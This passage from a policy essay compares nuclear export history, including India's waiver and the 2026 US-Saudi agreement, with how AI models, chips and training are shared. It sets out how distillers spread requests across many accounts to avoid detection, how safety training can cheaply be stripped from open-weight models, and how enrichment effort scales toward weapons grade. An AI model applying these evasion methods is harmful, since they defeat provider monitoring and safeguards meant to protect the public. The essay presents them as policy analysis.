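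Park's interest in nuclear weapons depended on how much he trusted the alliance with the United States. In June 1975 he said publicly that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection. A few years later, Carter's plan to withdraw the remaining American ground troops revived the worry, but Carter shelved the plan in 1979. American pressure on South Korea worked partly because the United States could also make the country want a bomb less by keeping troops there. The United States offered Pakistan aircraft and aid, but no comparable guarantee against India.

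American pressure helped stop the French reprocessing projects in both Pakistan and South Korea, yet Pakistan got the bomb and South Korea did not. Denying a government equipment mainly delays its weapons program. The United States could use the delay in South Korea and Taiwan because it had lasting influence over their governments' decisions. It had much less influence in Pakistan, where Khan's centrifuge work was already under way. Miller concedes that South Korea and Taiwan are easy cases, and few potential buyers today depend so heavily on one supplier.

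### The exemption for India

By 2005 India had been largely shut out of nuclear trade for three decades and had tested five more devices. That July, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would reopen the trade. India would divide its nuclear plants into civilian and military groups and put the civilian ones under safeguards. Congress passed the necessary exemption from American law in 2006. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group waived its full-scope safeguards requirement for India, after holdouts including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand dropped their objections, and the US-India agreement took effect that autumn.

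Supporters argued that India already had weapons and would not give them up, so the old policy, meant to keep it from getting them, was mostly limiting its electricity supply. The deal would put 14 of India's 22 existing and planned power reactors under safeguards, up from six. India would also continue its moratorium on tests, tighten its export controls and sign an Additional Protocol. Unlike Pakistan, it had no record of selling bomb technology. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then headed the IAEA, supported the deal. The Bush administration also wanted a strong partner in Asia as China grew.

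In *Oh Canada!*, a newspaper article written before the deal was final, Joseph Cirincione (2006), the Carnegie analyst who had accused India of cheating on CIRUS, argued against it. He pointed out that a third of the reactors would stay closed to inspectors. India was short of uranium, so if it could buy foreign fuel for its power stations, it could use more of its own ore for weapons and raise its output from 6–10 bombs a year to as many as 30. He also objected that the deal rewarded a country for staying outside the NPT while Washington was using that treaty to restrain Iran.

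His arithmetic was plausible, since uranium is interchangeable and inspectors cannot stop imports from freeing domestic ore for weapons. But so far India has not built weapons at anything like that rate. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 at the start of 2025, an increase of around seven a year. India may have chosen to build fewer than it could, so the deal may still have increased its capacity.

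The Bush administration had said the agreement with India would lead to sales of American reactors, but the Arms Control Association notes that no American company has sold one there since. India's Additional Protocol is also much weaker than the standard version. Critics had expected this because a country with a weapons program would never open all its sites. The main gain for nonproliferation was that more reactors came under inspection, and India chose which ones.

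Canada also changed its position. Its 1976 rule would have barred Canadian nuclear trade with India, but Canada signed a new nuclear cooperation agreement with India in 2010 and was shipping uranium there by 2015.

India's waiver may have mattered more as a precedent than for the fuel it let India buy. Pakistan asked for a similar exemption and did not get one. China had built power reactors at Chashma under contracts that predated its entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. It then agreed to build two more, saying that an earlier agreement covered them, and later supplied two much larger ones at Karachi. The United States and others said that new reactors for Pakistan were inconsistent with the group's rules, but they were in a poor position to insist because they had just obtained the waiver for India. All of these Chinese reactors are under IAEA safeguards, so they don't give Pakistan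 uninspected plutonium. But the full-scope rule was supposed to keep countries with uninspected plants from getting such reactors.

### The Saudi agreement of 2026

American cooperation agreements now vary in how much they require beyond the nine legal conditions. Under the strictest terms, known as the "gold standard", the recipient gives up enrichment and reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates accepted these terms in 2009. But only two of the twenty-six agreements in force, those with the Emirates and Taiwan, meet the standard, according to Menton's *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (2026). An agreement with Vietnam, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes fell short of the standard, still took effect in 2014.

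The Additional Protocol is much more common. Argentina and Brazil are the only current partners without one, and they inspect each other through a regional agency that works with the IAEA.

Saudi Arabia's energy minister and the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026 after more than a decade of talks, and President Donald Trump's administration sent it to Congress on 24 August. Like most American partners, Saudi Arabia would not have to meet the gold standard, but unusually it would not have to adopt the Additional Protocol either. The kingdom has no power reactor. It belongs to the NPT, but the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* explains that a protocol suspended most of its safeguards procedures until 2024. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb,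 Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible".

#### Enrichment

Under the agreement, the United States and Saudi Arabia will spend two years studying whether enriching uranium in Saudi Arabia makes sense, and can then agree in writing to go ahead. The agreement does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology. A plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5 percent, or up to 20 percent after a further study.

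Those limits sound far from the 90 percent that weapon builders prefer, but most of the effort comes at the beginning. Engineers measure enrichment effort in units of separative work, which they calculate from the masses of feed, product and waste and a function V of the U-235 fraction x in each:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

work = product × V(product) + waste × V(waste) − feed × V(feed)

Making one kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units of enrichment work if the waste contains 0.3 percent U-235. Making the same amount of U-235 in 5 percent fuel takes about 130 units, or 67 percent of the work, and in 20 percent uranium about 172 units, or 89 percent. The comparison ignores some losses in the last stages, but it shows why a country with a stock of reactor fuel and a working enrichment plant would be much closer to a bomb than one would expect from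 the percentages.

One option is a "black box", a plant that Americans would build and operate on Saudi soil without letting Saudi staff near the centrifuges. This is meant to prevent another theft like Khan's. The Arms Control Association warns that information could still leak through the joint study, the Saudi nuclear regulator or the declarations the IAEA requires, and that the Saudi government could seize the plant if relations broke down. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study recommends against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years. Two confidential letters accompany the agreement and may contain these details.

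Trump wrote that there would be "no enrichment of material". *Wright cites 'strong non-proliferation protocols' in Saudi 123 agreement before Congress* (Salem, 2026) quotes Wright telling reporters that accounts of the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement granting enrichment to Saudi Arabia were "just not true". He is right that the agreement doesn't grant enrichment yet, but it sets out a route to enrichment, which American agreements have rarely done. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) notes that the United States has never supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement.

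#### Inspection

The two governments negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA would carry it out. Inspectors could visit any part of a "covered site" with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there, and take environmental samples. Enrichment and reprocessing under the agreement could take place only at these sites.

The arrangement covers sites where Saudi Arabia cooperates with the United States. Uranium mines Saudi Arabia runs alone would apparently fall outside it, and so might plants it builds with another country. If visits to a covered site leave a question unanswered, the parties must consult the agency, but the text does not clearly allow inspectors to look elsewhere. The agreement should therefore make it hard to divert American-supplied material, but it does much less about hidden plants, the problem in Iraq that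 led governments to create the Additional Protocol.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, takes a more favorable view. In August he said that inspectors would check for undeclared activities, and in November he called the terms "a very satisfactory outcome" while acknowledging that an Additional Protocol provides more access. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* adds that he is running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States at least not to oppose him. His candidacy doesn't make him wrong, but the agreement's text does limit inspectors' access.

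#### The argument over leverage

The administration says the alternative is to leave the Saudi market to rivals with weaker rules. It told Congress that years of "inaction and indecision" had helped competitors and hurt American industry, according to PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*. In *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), the U.S. Department of Energy promises jobs, exports and "high standards" of nonproliferation. Saudi Arabia had already sought bids for its first two reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. Under the agreement, it would work with "qualified suppliers", a list meant to favor American firms.

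This argument has some merit. An American reactor program would give Washington decades of influence over fuel and parts, the kind of leverage it used in Taiwan. Saudi officials have refused the gold standard for years, so holding out for it might produce no agreement. The kingdom's energy minister said in 2023 that he wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including fuel for export.

The argument that other countries will sell if the United States refuses is weaker for enrichment than for reactors. Russia and China have shown little interest in selling enrichment technology, and Russia prefers to sell a reactor with fuel for its lifetime. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 rules, members should not export enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the buyer has an Additional Protocol or an interim arrangement approved by the IAEA's board. If the United States accepts its bilateral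 agreement with Saudi Arabia as a substitute, other exporters can claim the same freedom. A Saudi enrichment plant would also reduce American leverage, because a country that makes its own fuel is less affected when a supplier refuses to sell.

The United Arab Emirates' nuclear agreement with the United States lets it ask for new terms if a neighbor gets better ones. The United States made South Korea give up a French reprocessing plant fifty years ago, but is now negotiating with it over how much of the fuel cycle to allow, including a Korean enrichment program that would not use American technology.

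Members of Congress from both parties oppose the deal. Senator John Barrasso, a Republican, warned that the deal could make it harder to persuade Iran to give up enrichment, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, warned that it could push Iran toward a bomb. The pro-Israel lobby AIPAC objected in *Congress Must Carefully Review U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* (2026) that the text does not match Trump's assurances about enrichment and inspections. Trump has also said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords and so recognizing Israel, but the text does not include this condition.

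Congress can stop the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement only by passing a resolution against it, and in practice that would take enough votes to override a veto. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, forecast in early December 2026 that the agreement would take effect later that month. But Democrats had won both chambers in November, and the new Congress could still attach conditions to exports. No joint nuclear work can begin until the IAEA's board approves the inspection terms.

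## What the three cases imply for sharing AI

An AI company or a government can share AI by letting people abroad use a model that stays on its own computers, publishing a model for anyone to download, selling the chips that models run on, or training foreign researchers. Most of this sharing serves peaceful purposes, but the same help could let someone break into computer systems, plan military operations or, some researchers fear, make a biological weapon. AI suppliers therefore also rely on the separability assumption, which failed at CIRUS.

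### Proposals that borrow from nuclear history

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, proposed an AI version of Eisenhower's bargain. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI systems, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep dangerous systems away from non-members. The benefits would compensate members for accepting the restrictions. The United States and its allies could enforce the bargain by withholding chips, since they contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

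O'Keefe acknowledges the main weakness of his proposal, which is that a country might break the agreement and "still walk away with shared assets", such as computing hardware or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). India did much the same when it kept CIRUS running for decades after Canada ended cooperation. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits that are generous but useless to a country that breaks the agreement, though he leaves open how to design them. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's proposal *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (January 2026) also links AI governance to equitable access and a common way of evaluating advanced models.

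A bargain like this needs a line between what members may have and what they must give up. Hatz and her co-author doubt that anyone can draw it, because AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent and nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced system is safe. They suggest "if-then commitments", in which development continues unless tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of some ability that the parties agreed on beforehand. The line would then depend on test results, which are less dependable for an AI model than for a uranium sample, because a test can miss an ability that nobody thought to look for.

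Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance*, ask what AI policy can learn from the IAEA's double mission to promote nuclear technology and control it. They cite Fuhrmann's study and Brown and Kaplow's work on the IAEA's own aid. That research is a reason to hesitate before giving one AI agency both jobs. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, urges supporters of an AI agency modeled on the IAEA to consider the model's limits.

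AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison altogether. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most important use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI also has no ingredient like plutonium or enriched uranium that suppliers can withhold, and an export cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. AI becomes more useful gradually, whereas even one crude bomb transforms a country's position. The article instead recommends standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications.

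These are good arguments against an AI version of the NPT, but they should not reassure anyone who is about to share a powerful model. Nuclear suppliers had scarce materials that inspectors could weigh, and they still could not always keep their help from being used for weapons. AI models are easier to copy, so their suppliers should expect less from a promise of peaceful use. A broken promise is also harder to recognize with AI, because military use is a matter of degree. India's 1974 explosion forced its suppliers to respond, but an army that gradually uses more AI may never do anything so conspicuous.

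*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) defends the comparison on similar grounds. Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that many use it as a source of cautions rather than a template. The comparison is useful even when it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies differ. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan for international control because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could see O'Keefe's plan the same way, because it depends on an American lead in chips.

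### Whether AI has a dangerous part to hold back

Kroenig's distinction between sensitive and ordinary assistance gave nuclear suppliers a practical rule of selling reactors but withholding enrichment and reprocessing plants. AI suppliers could follow a similar rule if dangerous abilities came in separate products. For some years that seemed to be the case in biology, because researchers designed proteins with specialized programs that could do little else.

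OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported that the company's general-purpose GPT-6 models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. In laboratory tests, 35 of the 322 designs (10.9 percent) attached, with at least one success for every target, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized program, reported a 19 percent success rate.

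The difference between those rates is smaller in practice than it looks. If every design has the same independent chance p of working, the number a laboratory must test to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success is:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

This gives 26 designs at 10.9 percent and 15 at 19 percent. The two rates come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but a laboratory that can test 15 proteins can probably test 26.

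In OpenAI's experiment, specialized models still supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and helped choose which candidates to test. That may not last, since OpenAI's newest internal model beat RFdiffusion on a computer benchmark, by 43.7 percent to 27.8 percent. But nobody has yet checked those designs in a laboratory. Proteins that attach to a target are mainly useful as medicines, and the experiment does not show that GPT-6.2 could design a weapon.

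It does show that a supplier cannot withhold protein design simply by leaving out a biology program. The ability comes from the same reasoning and programming skills that make the model worth sharing, much as a uranium-fuelled reactor makes plutonium while it generates power. A supplier can train the model to refuse certain requests, but the ability probably remains.

Computer security provides more direct evidence. A joint report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China describes an open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under American export restrictions. In September 2026, an American developer found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, so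 it had an interest in the result, but the US standards agency NIST also rated the model the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far.

The same skill helps defenders, who need to find flaws before they can fix them. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the chairmen, the attacker used a Chinese penetration-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. Companies use such tools to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

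Suppliers can still share weaker models and withhold stronger ones. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 but kept its more advanced Muse Wonder to itself, citing security and performance. France similarly tried to send Iraq Caramel fuel, which could run a reactor but could not be used in a bomb. Sharing a weaker model is a more dependable precaution than sharing a strong one trained to refuse, because the recipient cannot unlock an ability the model never had. But someone can train the weaker model further or connect it to other tools, so the supplier has to guess what it could do after those changes.

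### What a supplier can see and take back

The ways of sharing AI leave the supplier with very different amounts of control.

| Way of sharing | What the supplier can still see | What it can withdraw | Closest nuclear failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Requests and accounts, but not how people use the answers | All further use | Khan's copying of centrifuge designs at a Dutch firm |
| Open-weight models | What users choose to publish | Only future versions | CIRUS, which ran on a promise without IAEA inspection |
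| Advanced chips | Sales, and sometimes locations | New chips, but not delivered ones | Pakistan's purchases of centrifuge parts from many companies |
| Training people | Who attended | Future places | Pakistan's transfer of civilian staff to weapons work |

#### Hosted access

Hosted access, in which customers use a model on its provider's computers, gives a supplier more control than any seller of reactors had. The provider can record requests, refuse some of them and close an account at once, leaving the customer with no copy of the model. Canada, by contrast, could not take back the CIRUS reactor, and at Tarapur even the used fuel gave India some leverage over the United States.

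The customer does keep the answers and can use them to train another model. This is called distillation, and it is common in the industry. The dispute is over companies and governments that do it without permission. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found that military-linked researchers had used distillation widely, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

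One of the papers came from PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they trained a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks, using summaries of software code written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. OpenAI could have closed their account afterward without affecting the new model.

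Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media. Anthropic does not sell access in China and says it watches for violations, but neither measure prevented this. The company warned that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. Such a model may therefore be less capable than the original but also less restricted.

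Monitoring is difficult because distillation can look like ordinary use. It can take tens of thousands of requests, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*, which sounds easy to notice. But suppose someone divides 100,000 requests among 1,000 accounts over 30 days:

100,000 ÷ (1,000 × 30) ≈ 3.3 requests per account per day

Many ordinary users ask more than that. The House chairmen say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers in this way. A provider can look for accounts that behave alike, but it has a harder task than the French staff at Osirak, who could have watched radioactive rods going in and out of the pool.

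Khan's theft is a close parallel, since he too had legitimate access to a civilian company's work and copied what he could see. But he could have seen centrifuge drawings, whereas a distiller sees only a model's output and must reconstruct the ability that produced it. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who analyzed more than 60 of the papers, believes Chinese researchers are closing this gap by capturing the models' reasoning steps as well as their answers.

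The Reuters evidence about the researchers' methods is fairly solid, because they described what they had done. The evidence of military value is weaker, because some of them used old or small American models and a published paper does not show that any army relies on the result. The broader accusations are more contested, since China rejects them and the Chinese company Moonshot denies an American claim that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

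A supplier's power to cut off access also matters only if the customer would struggle to replace what it lost. Miller's argument about nuclear power depended on countries being unable to replace their foreign fuel easily. Many customers can replace an AI model, though. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor have all used Chinese open-weight models, which American firms adopt because they are cheap, easy to customize and good. A customer who fears losing access has another reason to download a model instead.

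#### Open-weight models and the Llama license

Meta let people download its Llama models under terms that are the nearest AI equivalent of the CIRUS promise. The terms prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the Chinese army's leading research academy, published a paper on ChatBIT, a military tool that gathered and processed intelligence and answered questions to help with operational decisions. They had built it on Llama 2, as Pomfret and Pang (2024) revealed that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's*.

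Meta's terms were far clearer than the CIRUS assurance, which left "peaceful purposes" undefined. Nobody could plausibly argue that they permitted a tool for military intelligence, and Meta called that use "unauthorized". But Meta was in a weaker position than Canada. Canada had one customer, knew where the reactor was, could send people to look at it, and could end other nuclear help that India wanted. Meta had released its model publicly and had few ways to enforce its terms. Outsiders learned of ChatBIT because the researchers wrote about it, and a more secretive group could have done the same work unnoticed.

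It is unclear how much Llama helped. The researchers reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but did not say how they measured this or whether anyone used the tool. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, doubted that they had achieved much, because they had added only 100,000 military dialogue records, "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (word fragments) used to train such models.

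Pineau's comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. If each record had 500 tokens, the researchers added 50 million tokens, or 0.0025 percent of Meta's two trillion. Such a small addition may well have produced only a modest new ability, as Pineau thought, but it also means that Meta had supplied nearly all the training behind ChatBIT. India had to contribute much more to CIRUS, including uranium, local materials and a reprocessing plant, before it could get anything from the reactor to use in a bomb.

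In November 2024 Meta changed its policy to let US government agencies use its models, according to RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies. The US Defense Department had also been exploring military uses of open models. Meta's restriction on military use then depended partly on whose military was using the model. India had called the NPT discriminatory for a similar reason.

Chinese military researchers also need Llama less now, because they can distill hosted American models and Chinese companies publish strong models of their own. Meta returned to open releases with Muse Spark Open after keeping its new models closed for a period. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta gave the model extra safety training and said it met the thresholds in the company's own risk framework. Checking a model before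 release is sensible because Meta cannot recall it afterward, even if the check missed something.

The main difficulty is that copying is free and nothing goes missing. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters. If each takes up two bytes, the whole model is:

816 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1.6 terabytes

When a government takes 25 kilograms of uranium from a declared store, the store is 25 kilograms short, and IAEA accounting depends on that shortfall. Copying an AI model, which can fit on a portable drive, leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who counted copies at declared sites would learn nothing about copies elsewhere. The House chairmen add that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

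Safety training provides little protection once a model is released. Like the denatured nuclear fuel in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, it can be undone, but undoing it doesn't require the large, conspicuous effort that the fuel would. According to the House chairmen, someone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and outsiders would have no way to notice this happening on a private computer.

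Withdrawing a model that has spread is also harder than replacing equipment. After warnings about the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, Congress funded a $5 billion program to remove their devices from American networks, and the locations of those devices were known. The chairmen propose that companies keep a list of the AI components in their products. This would help careful companies, but it would rely on companies' own declarations, as inspectors in Iraq relied on the government's.

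#### Advanced chips

Chips are the part of AI most like nuclear material, because they are physical objects that can be counted and a few companies control their production. When O'Keefe wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made the machines needed to produce them. According to Hatz's review, Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than verifying past nuclear agreements if inspectors concentrated on hardware.

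The similarity is limited because chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect than uranium, and because inspectors cannot tell by counting them what they are computing. O'Keefe mentions devices built into chips that might block certain uses, but nobody knows how well these would hold up against a government determined to bypass them. Chips also have many legitimate buyers, as did the valves and inverters that Pakistan bought for its centrifuges.

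Export controls on chips, like those on centrifuge parts, have slowed buyers without stopping them. An April 2026 investigation by the House Select Committee on China found that China uses both legal and illegal means to get what it needs (*Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026). But the committee also found that China still cannot make leading AI chips in the quantity or quality it wants, which leaves it with weaker models and dependent on foreign cloud computing. The controls therefore seem to hinder China's AI development, despite what the committee calls gaps in policy and enforcement.

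Renting out chips through the cloud gives the supplier more control than selling them. If a foreign company rents time on chips in an American data center, the owner can see how much computing the company uses and end the contract. Once the chips are abroad, the supplier can only refuse to provide replacements and newer models. That is still useful because chips go out of date in a few years, whereas the French uranium in Iraq could still be used in a bomb a decade after delivery.

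Publishing model weights also undermines chip controls. Training an advanced model takes far more chips than running it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that the model runs on Apple desktop computers. A country that cannot buy enough chips to train such a model can still download it. The nuclear equivalent would be refusing to sell a country centrifuges while giving away enriched uranium that anyone could duplicate.

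#### Training people

Controls on training are probably the least promising. AI Frontiers notes that more physics PhDs also make it easier for a country to build weapons, yet "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons." A university that refuses new students still can't take back what earlier ones learned. Bhutto, for example, moved Pakistan's trained civilian staff to weapons work.

How much foreign training helps a country depends on how many specialists it already has. Pakistan had few nuclear specialists in the 1950s, so foreign training mattered. By contrast, the House Select Committee on China considers Chinese AI engineers among the best in the world, and a 2023 Georgetown University study counted 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general AI. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown, told Reuters that American and Chinese scientists collaborate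 too much for anyone to exclude China from new developments. Refusing university places to Chinese students would probably slow China very little and would deprive American laboratories of some good researchers. Refusing them to students from a country just starting to develop AI might matter more.

AI models could also become a form of training. A lack of tacit knowledge slowed Pakistan's centrifuge work, and O'Keefe worries that future models could help attackers overcome a similar gap in biology by troubleshooting their experiments as they work. He cited a RAND exercise in which the models tested gave would-be attackers little beyond what they could find online, but those models are now years out of date. If he is right, a supplier that offers a capable hosted model is also offering training, though it can monitor that training and stop it.

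### The costs of refusing to share

Refusing to share AI would deny people medicines, education and economic growth, and the countries with the least AI of their own would lose the most. O'Keefe expects that the first countries to develop advanced AI will get an outsized share of its benefits, which could make it harder for others to catch up. He considers sharing the gains a moral imperative. A country that gets nothing from an agreement also has little reason to accept its restrictions.

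Refusing to share AI may not keep it from spreading, since rival suppliers can fill the gap, as they did in the nuclear trade. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China's open AI strategy reinforces its industrial strength. The commission, which advises Congress, found that open models let China innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of chips, according to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*. Cheap models from Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax lead usage rankings on major platforms.

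American politicians have responded partly by calling for more sharing. The House chairmen regard Chinese open-weight models as a security risk, but they also recommend an American open-weight initiative to compete with those models. A bill that moved forward in Congress in September would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). An American alternative would reduce dependence on Chinese developers, but criminals and foreign armies could download it too.

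The argument about rivals is strongest for a model no more capable than those already available to download. Withholding such a model protects almost nobody and gives up whatever good it might do. The argument is weaker for abilities that no other supplier has released. Mythos Preview stayed off general release for about five months before an open-weight model reportedly matched its ability to build cyberattack tools. Five months would be a trivial delay in a nuclear program, but it may be long enough to fix many of the software flaws that such a model can find. Whether withholding the model was worthwhile depends on how many flaws people fixed in that time.

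Restrictions can also make a rival more determined. Hatz and her co-author warn that limits on chips could deepen international divisions and even provoke an arms race, and O'Keefe notes that China is trying to build an independent chip industry. Iraq's nuclear program grew from hundreds of scientists to thousands after Israel destroyed Osirak. Export controls are much milder than an air raid, and China would probably want its own chips anyway. The comparison therefore suggests only that a supplier should not count on a permanent advantage.

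Suppliers have options between publishing a model and withholding it. O'Keefe's list of possible benefits includes subsidized access to hosted models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity and cash. If the reserved capacity stays in the supplier's data centers, a country that breaks the agreement loses both that capacity and access to the models. It keeps the cash, the answers it has already received and the skills its people have learned, but has no working copy of the model.

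The recipient may reasonably object to that arrangement, because a government whose hospitals and tax offices depend on a foreign AI model has to trust the supplier not to cut it off over an unrelated dispute. The House chairmen worry that American companies could be cut off too, since Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A contract could reduce the problem by stating which uses would end the service and which disputes would not.
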